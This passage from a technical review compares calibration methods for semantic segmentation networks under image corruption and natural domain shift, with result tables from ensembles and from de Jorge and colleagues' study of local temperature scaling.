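| One network | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 58.3 |
| Five networks, logits averaged | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 70.2 |
| Five networks, probabilities averaged | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 68.2 |
| Probabilities averaged, then temperature scaling | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.062 | 68.2 |
| Probabilities averaged, then matrix scaling of their logarithms | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 56.9 |

Temperature scaling removed three quarters of the ensemble's calibration error on clean images and less than a third on corrupted ones. Averaging probabilities lowered ECE more than averaging logits did, because one very confident member can dominate an average of logits. If two members give a class 0.99 and 0.40, the average probability is 0.70, but averaging the logits gives 0.89. Matrix scaling fitted 420 parameters on 50 images. Under strong corruption, it changed the predicted label of 8.5% of the pixels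 and lowered the Dice score by 11 points.

The natural shifts were much harsher. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of European cities by day in good weather. The test images showed streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Each cell gives the mean intersection over union, another measure of overlap, followed by ECE, both in per cent.

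| Network and pretraining collection | Cityscapes | Indian streets | Bad weather and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 80.4 / 0.77 | 64.1 / 5.53 | 58.8 / 18.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B, full ImageNet | 81.6 / 0.81 | 65.7 / 5.27 | 60.6 / 20.07 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 76.4 / 0.67 | 57.5 / 5.18 | 47.5 / 19.47 |
| ResNet-50, full ImageNet | 76.5 / 0.65 | 57.2 / 5.20 | 46.7 / 19.63 |

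The newer ConvNeXt kept far more of its accuracy than the ResNet, but it was just as overconfident. This conflicts with the survey of image classifiers by Minderer and colleagues, where accuracy and calibration under shift improved together. Pretraining on the larger collection made almost no difference to calibration, before or after the shift. Like the survey's BiT test, this comparison varied the amount of pretraining but did not include a network trained without it.

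A temperature fitted on Cityscapes brought little improvement on the two shifted sets. De Jorge and colleagues then tried two ways of varying the temperature without target images. The first sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features and fits a temperature to each. A new image gets the temperature of its nearest cluster. This helped little, because the clusters contain images of sunny European streets and none resembles a snowstorm. They also show that calibrating clusters separately can increase the overall ECE. If a network is overconfident by 0.10 on half of the pixels in a bin and underconfident by 0.10 on the other half, the bin's error is zero. If separate temperatures leave both halves underconfident by 0.05, each half has improved but the bin's error is now 0.05.

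The second method, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to choose a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. It was clearly the best method on both shifted sets. In bad weather, it gave some models a lower ECE than a single temperature fitted on bad-weather images, even though it was trained only on Cityscapes. This was possible because a single temperature is the same for a clear patch of road and a blurred figure in fog. Local temperature scaling also made confidence better at separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones in bad weather.

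Local temperature scaling gained little over ordinary temperature scaling on the corrupted images of Kirscher and colleagues. With averaged logits, its ECE under strong corruption was 0.063, compared with 0.071 for ordinary temperature scaling. The method also still has the trade-off between source and target. When de Jorge and colleagues trained the small network on images from all three datasets, calibration improved further on the shifted streets but became noticeably worse on Cityscapes.
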